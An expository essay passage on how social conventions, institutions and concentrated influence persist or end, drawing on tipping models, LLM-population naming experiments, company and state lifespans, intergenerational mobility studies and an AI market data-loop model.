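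In the last row of the table, a person's chance of using B rises smoothly, from 5 percent when nobody else uses it to 50 percent when a quarter of the group does. In the original example, people ignore B until it becomes the better choice, apart from blind deviations. With the smooth response, the first few users make further users more likely, so B's share grows from 5 to 9 to 13 percent, and nearly everyone uses it by the seventh round. The change doesn't depend on many people deviating at once by chance, so the size of the group hardly matters.

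At this level of randomness, B spreads unaided only if it is roughly three quarters better than A. If B were 50 percent better instead of three times as good, its share would stall at about 10 percent, and a large group would again have to wait for a rare coincidence. Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young proved a more general result: if the advantage is large enough and people's responses are random enough, an innovation spreads quickly on any network, whatever its size. A convention is therefore most likely to last if the best available alternative is a modest improvement or none.

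### Committed minorities

Some people use an unpopular alternative on principle, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. In the example above, if 15 people always use B, only ten others need to deviate by chance, which happens about once in 100 rounds.

Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2018, with ten online groups of roughly 20 to 30 people. In each round, pairs looked at a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name, and they earned money when they matched. Groups soon settled on a shared name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one. The new name took over when confederates made up at least about 25 percent of the group, and the old name survived when they made up less.

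This 25 percent has a different origin from the threshold in the worked example, where B was three times as good. The names in the experiment were equally good, so someone choosing the better bet would have switched only after about half the group had. The confederates had influence out of proportion to their numbers because they never gave way and the others did. But the participants had only recently learned the name they gave up, the sums of money at stake were small, and they lost nothing else by changing. A written language or a payment system would be much harder to replace.

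Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with populations of AI language models. Most populations consisted of 24 copies of one model. The program picked two copies at random, asked each to choose a letter as a name, and gave both 100 points if the letters matched or took 50 from both if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last few interactions but was not told that it belonged to a population. The populations settled on a shared name without central direction and kept it indefinitely if undisturbed.

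The researchers then added a committed group of agents that always used the rival name. The share of the population this group had to make up to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name was already in place.

Ashery and colleagues attribute this range to the difference between what they call strong and weak conventions. Even when individual agents began with no measurable preference between two letters, their interactions usually led the population to one of them, which was then harder to dislodge. A population of Llama 3.1 70B agents that started on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents. Two conventions that look equally settled in the same kind of population can therefore differ enormously in how hard they are to leave. The percentages are probably a poor guide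 to newer systems, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and agents that remember at most five interactions have almost no habits to overcome.

Twenty-four agents is also a small population. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how the required share changes with population size, using four other models. In small populations, the result can vary considerably between runs, and the required share may rise or fall as the population grows. Above a certain size the share stabilizes, but it still differs between conventions. In large populations of one DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 percent could replace one word with another, while the reverse change needed more than 63 percent. For another pair of words, the population switched in one direction by itself, and no committed group of any size could cause the reverse change.

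If the share of committed members needed to change a convention stays the same as the population grows, large populations are well protected against accidental change but much less protected against organized change. At a threshold of 3 percent, a population of a million needs 30,000 committed members. An organized movement can recruit that many, and the effort grows only in proportion to the population. But the chance that the same share of people deviate independently in the same round shrinks exponentially with population size, provided the share is above the usual rate of deviation.

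A small committed minority can also change a convention if it has enough time. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated people on a network who adopt whichever practice has recently been more common among their neighbors. A committed minority moves around the network by trading places with neighbors. In many versions of the model the minority always wins eventually, so the researchers measured how long this takes. Movement shortened the time most, because it kept bringing committed members into contact with new people.

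This outcome is inevitable partly because committed members in the model never tire, die or change their minds, while everyone else can be converted. A real minority would have to recruit or raise replacements for as long as the change took, which could be several generations, and its children would grow up surrounded by the majority's practice.

### Permanent or very slow

In a finite population where everyone always has some fixed chance of deviating, no convention is permanent. A convention can be permanent only in models where deviations never happen or become rare quickly enough as the convention ages. People who call soft lock-in permanent usually mean that it is metastable, which means it lasts a long time but eventually ends. For a civilization of limited lifespan the difference may not matter, because the expected wait before a convention ends could be 10⁹⁹ weeks, which is longer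 than the stars will last.

How long the wait lasts depends largely on how people are connected. The extremely long waits occur in populations where everyone deals with everyone, so no small group can change on its own. If the same people are divided into communities that deal mostly with their own members, a clearly better practice can take hold in one community and spread from there. Ashery and colleagues paired their agents at random, and they expect that a more realistic social network could profoundly change the results. A single worldwide network whose members all need to be compatible with one another is closer to the slow case than a world of separate towns, although even in such a network most people deal regularly with only a few others.

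The enormous waiting times also depend on people deviating independently. Suppose that once in 500 years, on average, a war or a scandal makes everyone reconsider at once and more than a quarter of them try B. The average wait is then at most about 500 years, whether the population is a hundred or ten billion. In a large population where everyone deals with everyone, almost every escape would come from such a shared shock or from an organized minority. The close connections that keep a new practice from taking hold locally may also make shared shocks more common, because news of a failure reaches everyone at once.

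## How long have institutions and customs lasted?

In the models, a convention can last anywhere from a few weeks to longer than the stars, depending on assumptions that nobody can check very precisely. The historical record provides some observed lifespans. Researchers have counted the deaths of thousands of companies and hundreds of states, which is enough to estimate a hazard and examine whether it changes with age. Nobody has made a similar count for customs, although some are older than any company or state.

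### Listed companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies whose shares traded on North American markets between 1950 and 2009. They measured a company's lifespan from the year it first reported sales to a financial database to the year it stopped. Nearly 7,000 companies were still alive in 2009, so their full lifespans are unknown. Leaving out these survivors gives a half-life of about seven years, which is too low because it discards the longest-lived companies. Methods that use the survivors' known minimum ages give 10.5 to 12 years. A company's chance of dying in a given year seemed roughly constant with age, in every industry.

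In *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, Loderer and Waelchli (2013) studied 10,219 US companies listed between 1978 and 2009 and found that the hazard falls as companies age. With a company's other characteristics held at their averages, they estimate that a 5-year-old company has a 7.4 percent chance of failing or being bought within a year, compared with 5.8 percent for a 25-year-old company. They suggest that older companies fail less because they have learned from experience, and attract fewer buyers because they are already well run and have little room to grow. They also tested whether the hazard only seemed to fall because fragile companies disappear early, and concluded that this doesn't explain their result. In industries that were in trouble, however, older companies were more likely to fail than younger ones.

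Both studies count mergers and acquisitions as deaths (45 percent of deaths in the first study and about 55 percent in the second), so that can't explain the disagreement. The treatment of young companies may matter more. Daepp and colleagues found that fewer companies die in their first few years on the market than a constant hazard would predict, perhaps because they have just raised money from investors. Loderer and Waelchli exclude the first five years after listing. If the hazard starts low, rises and then slowly declines, it could look roughly flat over the whole period but falling over the later years. Loderer and Waelchli also measure age from incorporation, which is often long before listing, but they get much the same result when they count from listing.

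The two studies may not disagree by much. One of the curves Daepp and colleagues fitted gives a half-life of 10.5 years and levels off with 7.5 percent of the companies surviving. Taken literally, it implies a yearly hazard of 6.8 percent at the start, 5.5 percent after 20 years and 2.9 percent after 40. The last figure is uncertain because few companies stayed in the data that long, but Daepp and colleagues also say that very long-lived companies may be more common than a constant hazard would suggest.

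They also calculate that if 100 million companies faced a constant hazard of about 10 percent a year, about 4,500 would last a century and none would last two. But several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. The Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest company in the world, dates from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Some kinds of company must therefore have far lower hazards than listed companies. A typical listed company has practically no chance of lasting a thousand years on either study's figures.

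The ten-year half-life of listed companies mostly measures how long they stay independent and listed, so it is weaker evidence against soft lock-in than it seems. Bankruptcies and liquidations make up only 8 percent of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues recorded. When one bank buys another, most customers keep their accounts, and moving elsewhere is as much trouble as before. A company's customers may therefore stay locked in, under a new owner, for much longer than the half-life suggests.

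### States and empires

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of analysis to 324 states from the four millennia before 1800. The risk that a state would end rose for about two centuries after its founding and then leveled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. A second database, covering 291 societies, gave a similar result. If this is right, states do not become more entrenched with age, at least during their first two centuries.

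Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity, among other causes, weaken states over time, but the statistics don't show what the causes are. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes one of their examples, the Pueblo farming societies of what is now the southwestern United States. These societies went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article in a university magazine, says that such examples are not proof and that most premodern states left no suitable data. Scheffer also told the magazine that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival.

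In an earlier study of 41 ancient empires, Samuel Arbesman found an average duration of 220 years and a risk of ending that stayed roughly constant with age, according to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. His data come from Rein Taagepera's measurements of how much land each empire held. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, measures duration from when an empire first reaches 80 percent of its largest stable size to when it shrinks to half that size. This leaves out the years of growth, when much of the increase in risk might occur.

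But that can't be the whole explanation. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti 2025) used start and end dates for 168 empires and again found lifespans consistent with a constant hazard. The average was 298 years, and half lasted at least 210. The paper also estimated each empire's size over time by counting the modern countries it covered. On average, empires were about as large when they ended as they had usually been, so their size gave little warning.

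The rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found may also come from missing data. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that collapsed after a few years may leave no trace, or historians may class it as an uprising. Researchers built much of one of the two databases by sampling once every hundred years, which can miss short-lived states. If such states are missing, young states will look safer than they were.

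For example, suppose that every state has a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year, which gives an average lifespan of 200 years. Suppose also that the chance of a state appearing in the database is

1 − exp(−t/200)

where t is the number of years it lasted. A state that lasted 50 years has a 22 percent chance of appearing and one that lasted 500 years has a 92 percent chance. The recorded lifespans would then cluster around 140 years and average 300, so the database would overstate the average by half and suggest that states are safest when young. Wand fitted a model of this kind to both databases. It did about as well as rising risk on one and slightly worse on the other. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, but their data can't rule out a constant hazard.

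The results also depend on what counts as one state. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted about 1,000 years according to Taagepera and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's data. Taagepera suspects that its apparent durability reflects ignorance of its breakdowns. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the database from which Scheffer and colleagues drew their 324 states. The database covers more than 440 states up to 2021 but leaves out Elam because its statehood or dates were too uncertain. It counts a total collapse, a new dynasty or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's change from republic to empire, as the end of a state. Many peasants must have lived through such an ending and paid the same taxes afterwards. Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

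States are also an imperfect guide to soft lock-in because they keep their position by force. Even with armies, they usually end within a few centuries, which makes permanence seem less likely. But states have enemies who would gain from destroying them, whereas hardly anyone would gain from destroying a convention about which day is Tuesday.

### The office, the week and caste

An office can far outlast the people who hold it, even when they are removed violently. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, according to Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The office of emperor lasted more than 2,100 years, over 200 times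 the half-life of a reign. Rebels who overthrew a dynasty usually wanted the throne for themselves, so they kept the office. This was not soft lock-in, since emperors killed people who challenged them.

The seven-day week is probably the best example of mostly soft lock-in that has lasted more than a thousand years. Jews observed it well before the Christian era, and it spread through the Roman Empire in the first centuries CE. It doesn't divide evenly into the month or the year. People keep it because worship, markets, schools and days off depend on agreeing what day it is, and anyone who privately adopted an eight-day week would miss most of them. The calendar reform of 1582 skipped ten dates without changing the order of the weekdays. In the countries that adopted the reform at once, the day after Thursday, October 4 was Friday, October 15.

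Force did play some part in the survival of the seven-day week. The emperor Constantine made Sunday an official day of rest in 321, and many later governments punished people for working on it. But governments have also tried to replace the week by force and failed. Revolutionary France introduced a ten-day week in 1793, restored Sunday as the day of rest for officials in 1802 and dropped the whole calendar at the start of 1806. The Soviet Union gave workers staggered days off in a five-day cycle in 1929, replaced this with a six-day week in 1931 and returned to seven days in 1940. The French system gave people one full day of rest in ten, and the first Soviet system often gave members of the same family different days off. Both were arguably worse than the seven-day week, so neither case proves that it could withstand a better rival.

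Marriage within caste in India is also very old, but the lock-in is much less soft. Moorjani and colleagues estimated in *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India* (2013) that Indian populations mixed widely between about 4,200 and 1,900 years ago. After that, even closely related groups rarely intermarried. Families have practical reasons to conform, since relatives and caste members provide work, loans and spouses.

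The economist George Akerlof showed in 1976 how such a rule can survive even if everyone dislikes it. Suppose a caste expels anyone who breaks the rule, and also anyone who continues to deal with the person expelled. Each member then obeys and helps to punish others, because refusing would mean expulsion. This needs no central authority, but it isn't soft lock-in, because the other members stop people from leaving. In practice, enforcement has included beatings and the murder of couples. This violence continues, but the custom has clearly outlasted its legal support. The law now permits marriage between castes and the constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability, yet only about one marriage in twenty crossed caste lines in a national survey from 2011–12.

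The same mixture appears in other old customs. Several religions are more than 2,000 years old, and parents pass them on willingly, but for much of that time rulers also punished heresy or conversion. Korean custom long forbade marriage between people with the same surname and ancestral home, and South Korean law also banned it until the Constitutional Court ruled against the ban in 1997. These cases therefore don't show how long the practices would have lasted if people had been free to abandon them.

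### Hatred in the same towns, six centuries apart

Economists have looked for soft persistence by comparing places. If an event from centuries ago still predicts how people in the same towns behave today, something must have carried its influence across generations.

Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, applied this method to antisemitism in Germany. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth compared 325 towns where they could tell whether this had happened. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times more likely in towns with a medieval pogrom. In 1928, when the Nazi Party won 2.6 percent of the national vote, its share in these towns was 1.5 times as high as in the others.

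The figure for attacks rests on very few events. Voigtländer and Voth recorded 20 pogroms in the 1920s, 19 of them in towns with a history of medieval violence. One more in a town without that history would have cut the ratio by about half. Most towns with a medieval pogrom had no attack in the 1920s. The votes are better evidence in this respect because every town had some. So are the deportations and the letters to a Nazi newspaper, which followed the same pattern.

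Local customs kept hatred of Jews alive, though nobody required later generations to share it. Some churches displayed obscene carvings of Jews, and passion plays portrayed them as the killers of God. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated the anniversary of its 1337 attack on Jews every year until 1968. Most of the towns were small, and people rarely moved in or married outsiders. The link with the Middle Ages was weaker in towns that traded over long distances or grew quickly after 1750. This fits the idea that a local norm lasts longest where people seldom meet anyone who doesn't share it. Force also helped create these conditions, since murder and expulsion left many areas with hardly any Jews who could contradict the stereotypes.

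Voigtländer and Voth chose two periods when hostility rose across the whole country, so their results concern which towns were most hostile at those times. The differences between towns could have persisted even if overall hostility rose and fell many times in between. This is weaker persistence than a value staying fixed for six centuries.

### Does geography inflate these results?

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argued that many findings of this kind could be statistical accidents. Neighboring towns tend to be alike in religion, wealth, dialect and much else, so 325 towns do not provide 325 independent observations. Suppose the towns came in groups of ten identical towns. There would be only about 32 independent observations, and the usual formula would understate the standard error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A result that seemed to be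 four standard errors from zero, and so almost impossible by chance, would be only about 1.3 standard errors away, which could easily happen by chance.

Kelly generated artificial data that were random except that nearby places had similar values. One such variable often appeared to predict another with high statistical significance. Kelly then took more than two dozen published persistence studies and replaced the historical variable in each with this kind of noise. In many cases the noise explained the modern outcome better than the original variable did.

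Researchers can reply by comparing places so close together that they share the same regional background. They can also point out that any correction depends on how far one assumes the resemblance between neighbors extends, and that a very cautious assumption can hide a real effect. Voigtländer and Voth report that the link in their data remains after they control for the economic, geographical and institutional features associated with medieval pogroms. The link is also weaker in trading towns, as one would expect if isolation preserved the hatred, and this counts against pure accident. But Kelly's objection applies here too, because the trading towns of the Hanseatic League lay mostly in northern Germany, and their difference from other towns could reflect something else about the north.

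Kelly's argument is a good reason to distrust the extreme statistical confidence common in this literature, but it doesn't show that any particular result is false. The German result has a plausible mechanism and holds for several measures of antisemitism, so it probably reflects some real continuity, though it is much less clear how strong that continuity was.

### The missing customs and the changing ones

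People who discuss long-lived customs nearly always start with ones that still exist, such as the seven-day week. The Romans' eight-day market cycle and the ancient Egyptians' ten-day divisions of the month both disappeared. To estimate how quickly customs die out, we would need to list all the customs that existed at some date, including the many that left no record, and count how many were still in use later. The seven-day week shows that a largely soft convention can last for two millennia, but we can't tell from it whether one in ten such conventions lasts that long or one in a million.

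Studies of persistence have a related problem, because researchers tend to look where they suspect the past still matters, and a finding that it doesn't is harder to publish. Voigtländer and Voth themselves note that attitudes to homosexuality, working women and premarital sex have changed radically since the 1960s.

Institutions and customs can also change while keeping their names. Christian churches that once accepted slavery now condemn it. The seven-day week has kept its length and order, but for many people the day set aside for worship has become part of the weekend. Such changes may even be the reason some institutions and customs last. Tim Lenton, another of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's account that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so. If this is common, an institution's great age may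 be a sign that its values and practices were never locked in.

A practice can also outlast the organization above it. The Hyksos, who came from Syria, conquered Egypt in the seventeenth century BCE, and Taagepera counts their conquest as the end of an empire. But the Hyksos gradually adopted Egyptian culture, so a history of Egyptian customs would show a much smaller break at this point than a list of empires does.

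## Does concentrated influence grow or fade?

Few companies or states last more than a few centuries, but when they end, their influence passes to others. Wealth, market share and social standing might compound, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead, or might drift back towards the average. Influence might also stay just as concentrated while its holders change.

The modern study of compounding began with science, when the sociologist Robert Merton described the "Matthew effect" in 1968. He named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. A famous scientist gets more credit than an unknown one for similar work, and the credit brings funding and students, which make further successes more likely. Any process in which having more of something brings in more of it is called cumulative advantage.

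In 1976 Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a model of scientific citations in which papers attract new citations roughly in proportion to those they already have. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied a similar rule to growing networks and called it preferential attachment. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) treats both models as variants of Pólya's urn.

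In Barabási and Albert's model, members join a network one at a time, and each newcomer links to m existing members, favoring them in proportion to the links they have. By the time the network has t members, the one that joined in position s has on average

m·√(t/s)

links. The tenth member therefore keeps about ten times as many links as the thousandth, however large the network becomes. But its share of all links shrinks, because the total grows in proportion to t. While the network grows a hundredfold, an early member's links grow only tenfold, and it is left with a tenth of its former share. An early lead over any particular rival can last indefinitely without turning into control of the whole. For one member to end up with nearly everything, popularity has to attract new links more than proportionally, just as one color takes over an urn only if β is greater than 1.

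### Luck can concentrate influence by itself

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Inequality still widens under this rule, even though large firms have no advantage, because some firms happen to have several good years and their gains compound.

Suppose many firms start out equal, and the logarithm of each firm's yearly growth factor varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest 1 percent will hold about 9 percent of the total after 25 years, 37 percent after a century and 95 percent after 400 years. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) recounts the economist Michał Kalecki's 1945 objection that the variance of log size rises by the same amount every year, so the distribution never stabilizes.

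Preferential attachment and Gibrat's law both give large and small members the same expected percentage growth, but luck affects the two processes differently. Shares in Pólya's urn settle because each draw matters less than the one before. Under Gibrat's law, a large firm is as likely as a small one to lose 20 percent in a bad year, so firms keep overtaking one another, though less and less often. If one firm is larger than another after 100 years, it has a two-thirds chance of being the larger one after 400.

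A real incumbent is more like the urn if its customers decide independently, and more like a firm under Gibrat's law if one shock can drive many of them away at once.

### A stable shape with changing leaders

A small change to Gibrat's law stops inequality from widening forever:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

Here x is the size of a firm or fortune, a is a growth factor drawn at random in each period, and b is a positive amount added regardless of size, such as wages or new customers. x is best measured relative to the average, since otherwise ordinary economic growth would look like growing influence.

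What happens depends on the average of log a. The plain average can mislead, because a gain of 50 percent followed by a loss of 40 percent leaves only 90 percent of the original, even though the average change is positive. When the average of log a is below zero, large positions tend to shrink and b keeps small ones from vanishing. Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that under mild conditions the distribution then settles into a shape whose upper tail follows a power law,

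P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

where α is the positive number for which the average of a^α equals 1. A lower α means more inequality. *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality* (2018) notes that this process explains such tails in systems that don't grow, whereas preferential attachment explains them in systems that do.

A simple example uses a minimum size in place of b, since *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* shows that the two have much the same effect. In each period, a firm has a 1 in 4 chance of doubling and a 3 in 4 chance of halving, but no firm falls below size 1. Once the distribution settles, the number of firms growing from size 4 to size 8 must equal the number shrinking from size 8 to size 4. A quarter of the firms at size 4 therefore equals three quarters of the firms at size 8, so there are a third as many at size 8. The same ratio holds at every step, so α is about 1.58.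 Two thirds of the firms are at size 1, and the 1.2 percent at size 16 or above account for about 20 percent of the combined size of all firms.

A firm of size 16 nevertheless falls to size 1 after eight periods on average. If a period is ten years, a typical leader is back at the bottom within a century, while the top 1.2 percent of firms hold a 20 percent share for a thousand years. If the same distribution instead froze, with a equal to 1 and b equal to 0, the same firms would lead forever. Concentration would be identical in both societies, so we couldn't tell them apart by measuring it, however precisely.

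*Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* (2026) applies the formula to the volumes of ancient Japanese burial mounds, taking a as the result of competition between rulers and b as income such as the yearly harvest. Under Zipf's law, α is 1, so doubling the size threshold halves the number of mounds above it. This pattern appears if a ruler's chance of surviving each contest, multiplied by the factor by which the survivor's power grows, equals 1. A ruler with an even chance of survival, for example, would have to double in power by winning. The volumes alone can't show whether the same families kept building the largest mounds.

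When the average of log a is above zero, size grows without limit and b soon stops mattering. *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* (2021) explains that the logarithm of size then approaches a bell curve that keeps spreading out, much as under Gibrat's law. If everyone draws growth factors from the same distribution, leaders can still change places. A lead is most secure when the leader keeps growing faster than everyone else. An advantage of one percentage point a year would multiply the leader's relative size by about 21,000 over a thousand years.

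### Does success cause more success?

We can't tell whether success compounds by looking at who succeeded in the past. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove this with Pólya's urn, in which drawing a ball of one color makes that color more likely on later draws. If someone instead picks a number p at random between 0 and 1 and draws balls that are each red with probability p, any sequence of colors is exactly as likely as it would be from the urn, even though earlier draws have no influence on later ones. A scientist whose papers always attract citations might therefore have more talent or might have benefited from early luck, and no statistical test on the citations alone can distinguish the two explanations.

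In this example, both explanations give the same forecast of how long the lead will last, but the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to end it. If accumulated users or reputation keep a firm ahead, a rival that acquired them could catch up, but this wouldn't help much if the firm is simply better.

Experiments can separate the two by assigning success at random or by running the same competition several times. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest each joined one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

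Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later version of the experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity rankings. Most songs falsely shown as popular became popular, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Social influence can therefore sustain an undeserved lead, though less well against a much better rival. Neither experiment introduced new songs over time, so both are weak evidence about what happens over decades or centuries.

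Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues gave arbitrary help to randomly chosen people on four real websites. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports these results:

| Arbitrary help | Later success | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation to a new Kickstarter project | Further donations | 39% | 70% |
| Endorsement of an Epinions review | "Very helpful" rating within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
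| Award to a productive Wikipedia editor | Another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Twelve signatures on a Change.org petition | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

This is good evidence that success can cause more success. But most of these measures record whether any further success followed, which could happen without a runaway lead. The researchers also found that doubling a donation did not double its benefit. In an urn model where feedback is always weaker than proportional, equally attractive options end up with equal shares, however far ahead one starts.

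Evidence from scientific careers is mixed. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite a European grant competition in which people who scored just above the funding threshold later won grant money at about twice the rate of those just below it. In the United States, *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that scientists who narrowly missed an early grant were more likely to leave the system, but those who stayed later outperformed the narrow winners.

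### What is left after ten generations

Mean reversion is the tendency of an unusually high or low position to drift back towards the average. If each generation of a family passes on a fixed share β of its advantage, the share left after n generations is βⁿ. The table assumes 30 years per generation.

| Passed to each generation | Left after 10 generations | Left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
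| 50% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 70% | 3% | 0.0008% |
| 79% | 9% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 98% | 82% | 51% |

Small differences in β have large effects over this length of time, and the correlation between parents' and children's incomes is a poor estimate of β. In *Multigenerational Inequality*, Stuhler (2025) uses the term "iterated regression fallacy" for multiplying that correlation by itself to estimate persistence over more generations. Suppose families pass on 80 percent of some underlying advantage, such as education and contacts, but that advantage explains only half the variation in income. The correlation between parents and children is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The correlation between grandparents and grandchildren is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, twice the 0.16 you get by squaring 0.4.

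The economic historian Gregory Clark tried to measure the underlying rate at which status persists across generations by tracking the average status of people with rare surnames, so that individual luck would largely cancel out. Solon (2018), in *What Do We Know So Far about Multigenerational Mobility*, quotes Clark's conclusion that the rate is between 0.7 and 0.8 regardless of social structure or government policy. Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, used a lineage of 422,374 English people and found that correlations in status were multiplied by 0.79 with each generation, a rate that did not change between 1600 and 2022.

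Critics doubt that surnames measure how much individual families pass on. Surnames can also indicate race or region, and a gap between such groups may persist even when families within each group move up or down quickly. Solon also sees no reason to expect the same rate of persistence in every society. In rural China, for example, grandparents' education strongly affected whether children stayed in school if they all lived together, but made little difference otherwise. Stuhler reviews studies that follow actual family links and estimate the underlying rate for education and occupation at roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

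Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, explain why surnames give higher estimates of persistence. People with the same surname may share only a distant ancestor, so they are alike mainly in traits that fade slowly, such as where they live. A trait passed on at a rate of 0.2 has almost disappeared after three generations, while one with a rate of 0.8 takes about twenty. A family's total advantage therefore fades quickly at first and then more slowly, much as the average hazard falls when fragile institutions disappear first. Surname estimates may overstate how much parents pass to their children and still be a better guide to the distant future.

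The longest direct comparison comes from Florence. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) uses surnames to match people in a 1427 tax survey with taxpayers in 2011. It finds an earnings elasticity of 0.04, so 10 percent higher earnings among ancestors predict about 0.4 percent higher earnings among descendants. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings rather than the 10th earn about 5 percent more today, and the corresponding gap in real estate wealth is 12 percent.

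That effect is small but surprising. According to a summary of *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, the elasticity between fathers and sons ranges from less than 0.2 in Scandinavia to almost 0.5 in Italy, Britain and the United States. Even at 0.5, about one millionth of an initial advantage would be left after twenty generations. For 0.04 to be left, the elasticity would have to average about 0.85. Barone and Mocetti estimate that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than today, which may explain part of the difference.

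The links between ancestors and descendants are only probable, and the data omit families that left Florence or whose surnames died out. Barone and Mocetti found that people with matched and unmatched surnames had similar earnings and wealth, and reassigning surnames at random confirmed that the real ones carried information. The result probably reflects some real persistence, but a 5 percent advantage is far less than the control Florence's richest families had over the city in the fifteenth century.

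Even at Clark's high persistence rate, almost none of a family's advantage remains after a thousand years, partly because people marry outside their own family. If a child inherits the average of two parents' advantages and the correlation between spouses is m, the rate is (1 + m)/2. In Clark's model m is 0.57, which gives a rate of 0.785. Clark replies to critics of the model's genetic interpretation in *Hereditarian Fallacies*, but families could produce a similar pattern by passing on culture. A company or foundation doesn't have to merge with another every generation, so its advantages need not fade for this reason.

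Economists have measured how quickly companies' abnormal profits, those above or below the average return, fade. Dennis Mueller began this research in the 1970s, and studies of large firms in several countries have typically found that between a fifth and a half of an abnormal profit remains a year later. Even if half remained each year, only about a thousandth would be left after ten years. But Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), which followed several hundred large American manufacturers over about two decades, found that firms didn't all return to the same level, and some seemed likely to stay more profitable than average. Some firms can therefore keep an advantage for decades, even though temporary windfalls fade quickly. The data cover too short a period to show whether such advantages last for centuries.

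### A data loop in AI

AI could make influence compound if using a system improved it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model a market in which a better AI model attracts more users, whose requests and corrections provide data that make the model better still. A firm's stock of useful data, D, changes according to

dD/dt = η·Q − μ·D

where Q is how much people use its model, η is the amount of useful data gained from each unit of use, and μ is the rate at which data go out of date. The ratio η/μ measures the strength of the loop.

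Zhang and Zhang simulated four firms over 20 years and gave one of them 10 percent more data at the start. When the ratio η/μ was below about 1.5, the lead faded and each firm ended up with roughly a quarter of the market. Above that, the leader took nearly the whole market, no matter how much its rivals later spent on research.

Nobody knows which side of the threshold the real AI industry is on. The baseline value of 1.2 is not a measurement; Zhang and Zhang chose it to be below the threshold. Their mathematics doesn't support the figure of 1.5 either. According to their formula, the market tips if

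[ηQ/(μD)] · θ(1 − 1/N) · γ(1 − α) > δ₂

where N is the number of firms, θ is how strongly customers respond to quality, γ(1 − α) is how much additional data improve a model, and δ₂ is the extra rate at which a lagging firm's model loses value. In a steady state, new data exactly replace the data that go out of date, so ηQ equals μD and the first term is 1. The strength of the loop then drops out of the formula. With their own values for the other terms, the left side is about 1.58 and the right side is 0.6, so the market would always tip, even in the baseline case that they describe as stable.

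The formula also treats δ₂ as a force that keeps firms level, but δ₂ penalizes lagging firms, so it should make it harder for them to catch up, as it does in the simulations. The general idea that a strong enough loop can tip a market is still sound, but the threshold of 1.5 shouldn't guide policy.

In the model, investment matters as well as data, so a dominant firm has to keep investing to stay dominant. In one simulation, a firm that permanently raised its investment by half took nearly the whole market within five years. In another, a market leader that stopped investing lost nearly all its customers within three years.

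To find out whether the real loop is strong enough, researchers would need to measure several things:

- How much user data improve a model that already has a great deal of other training data. A developer could test this by withholding a random part of its user data from a training run and comparing the results.
- How quickly the data lose their value. The same developer could train versions of a model on data of different ages and compare them on current requests.
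- How many customers switch when one model becomes better than another.
- How much of the improvement reaches competitors.

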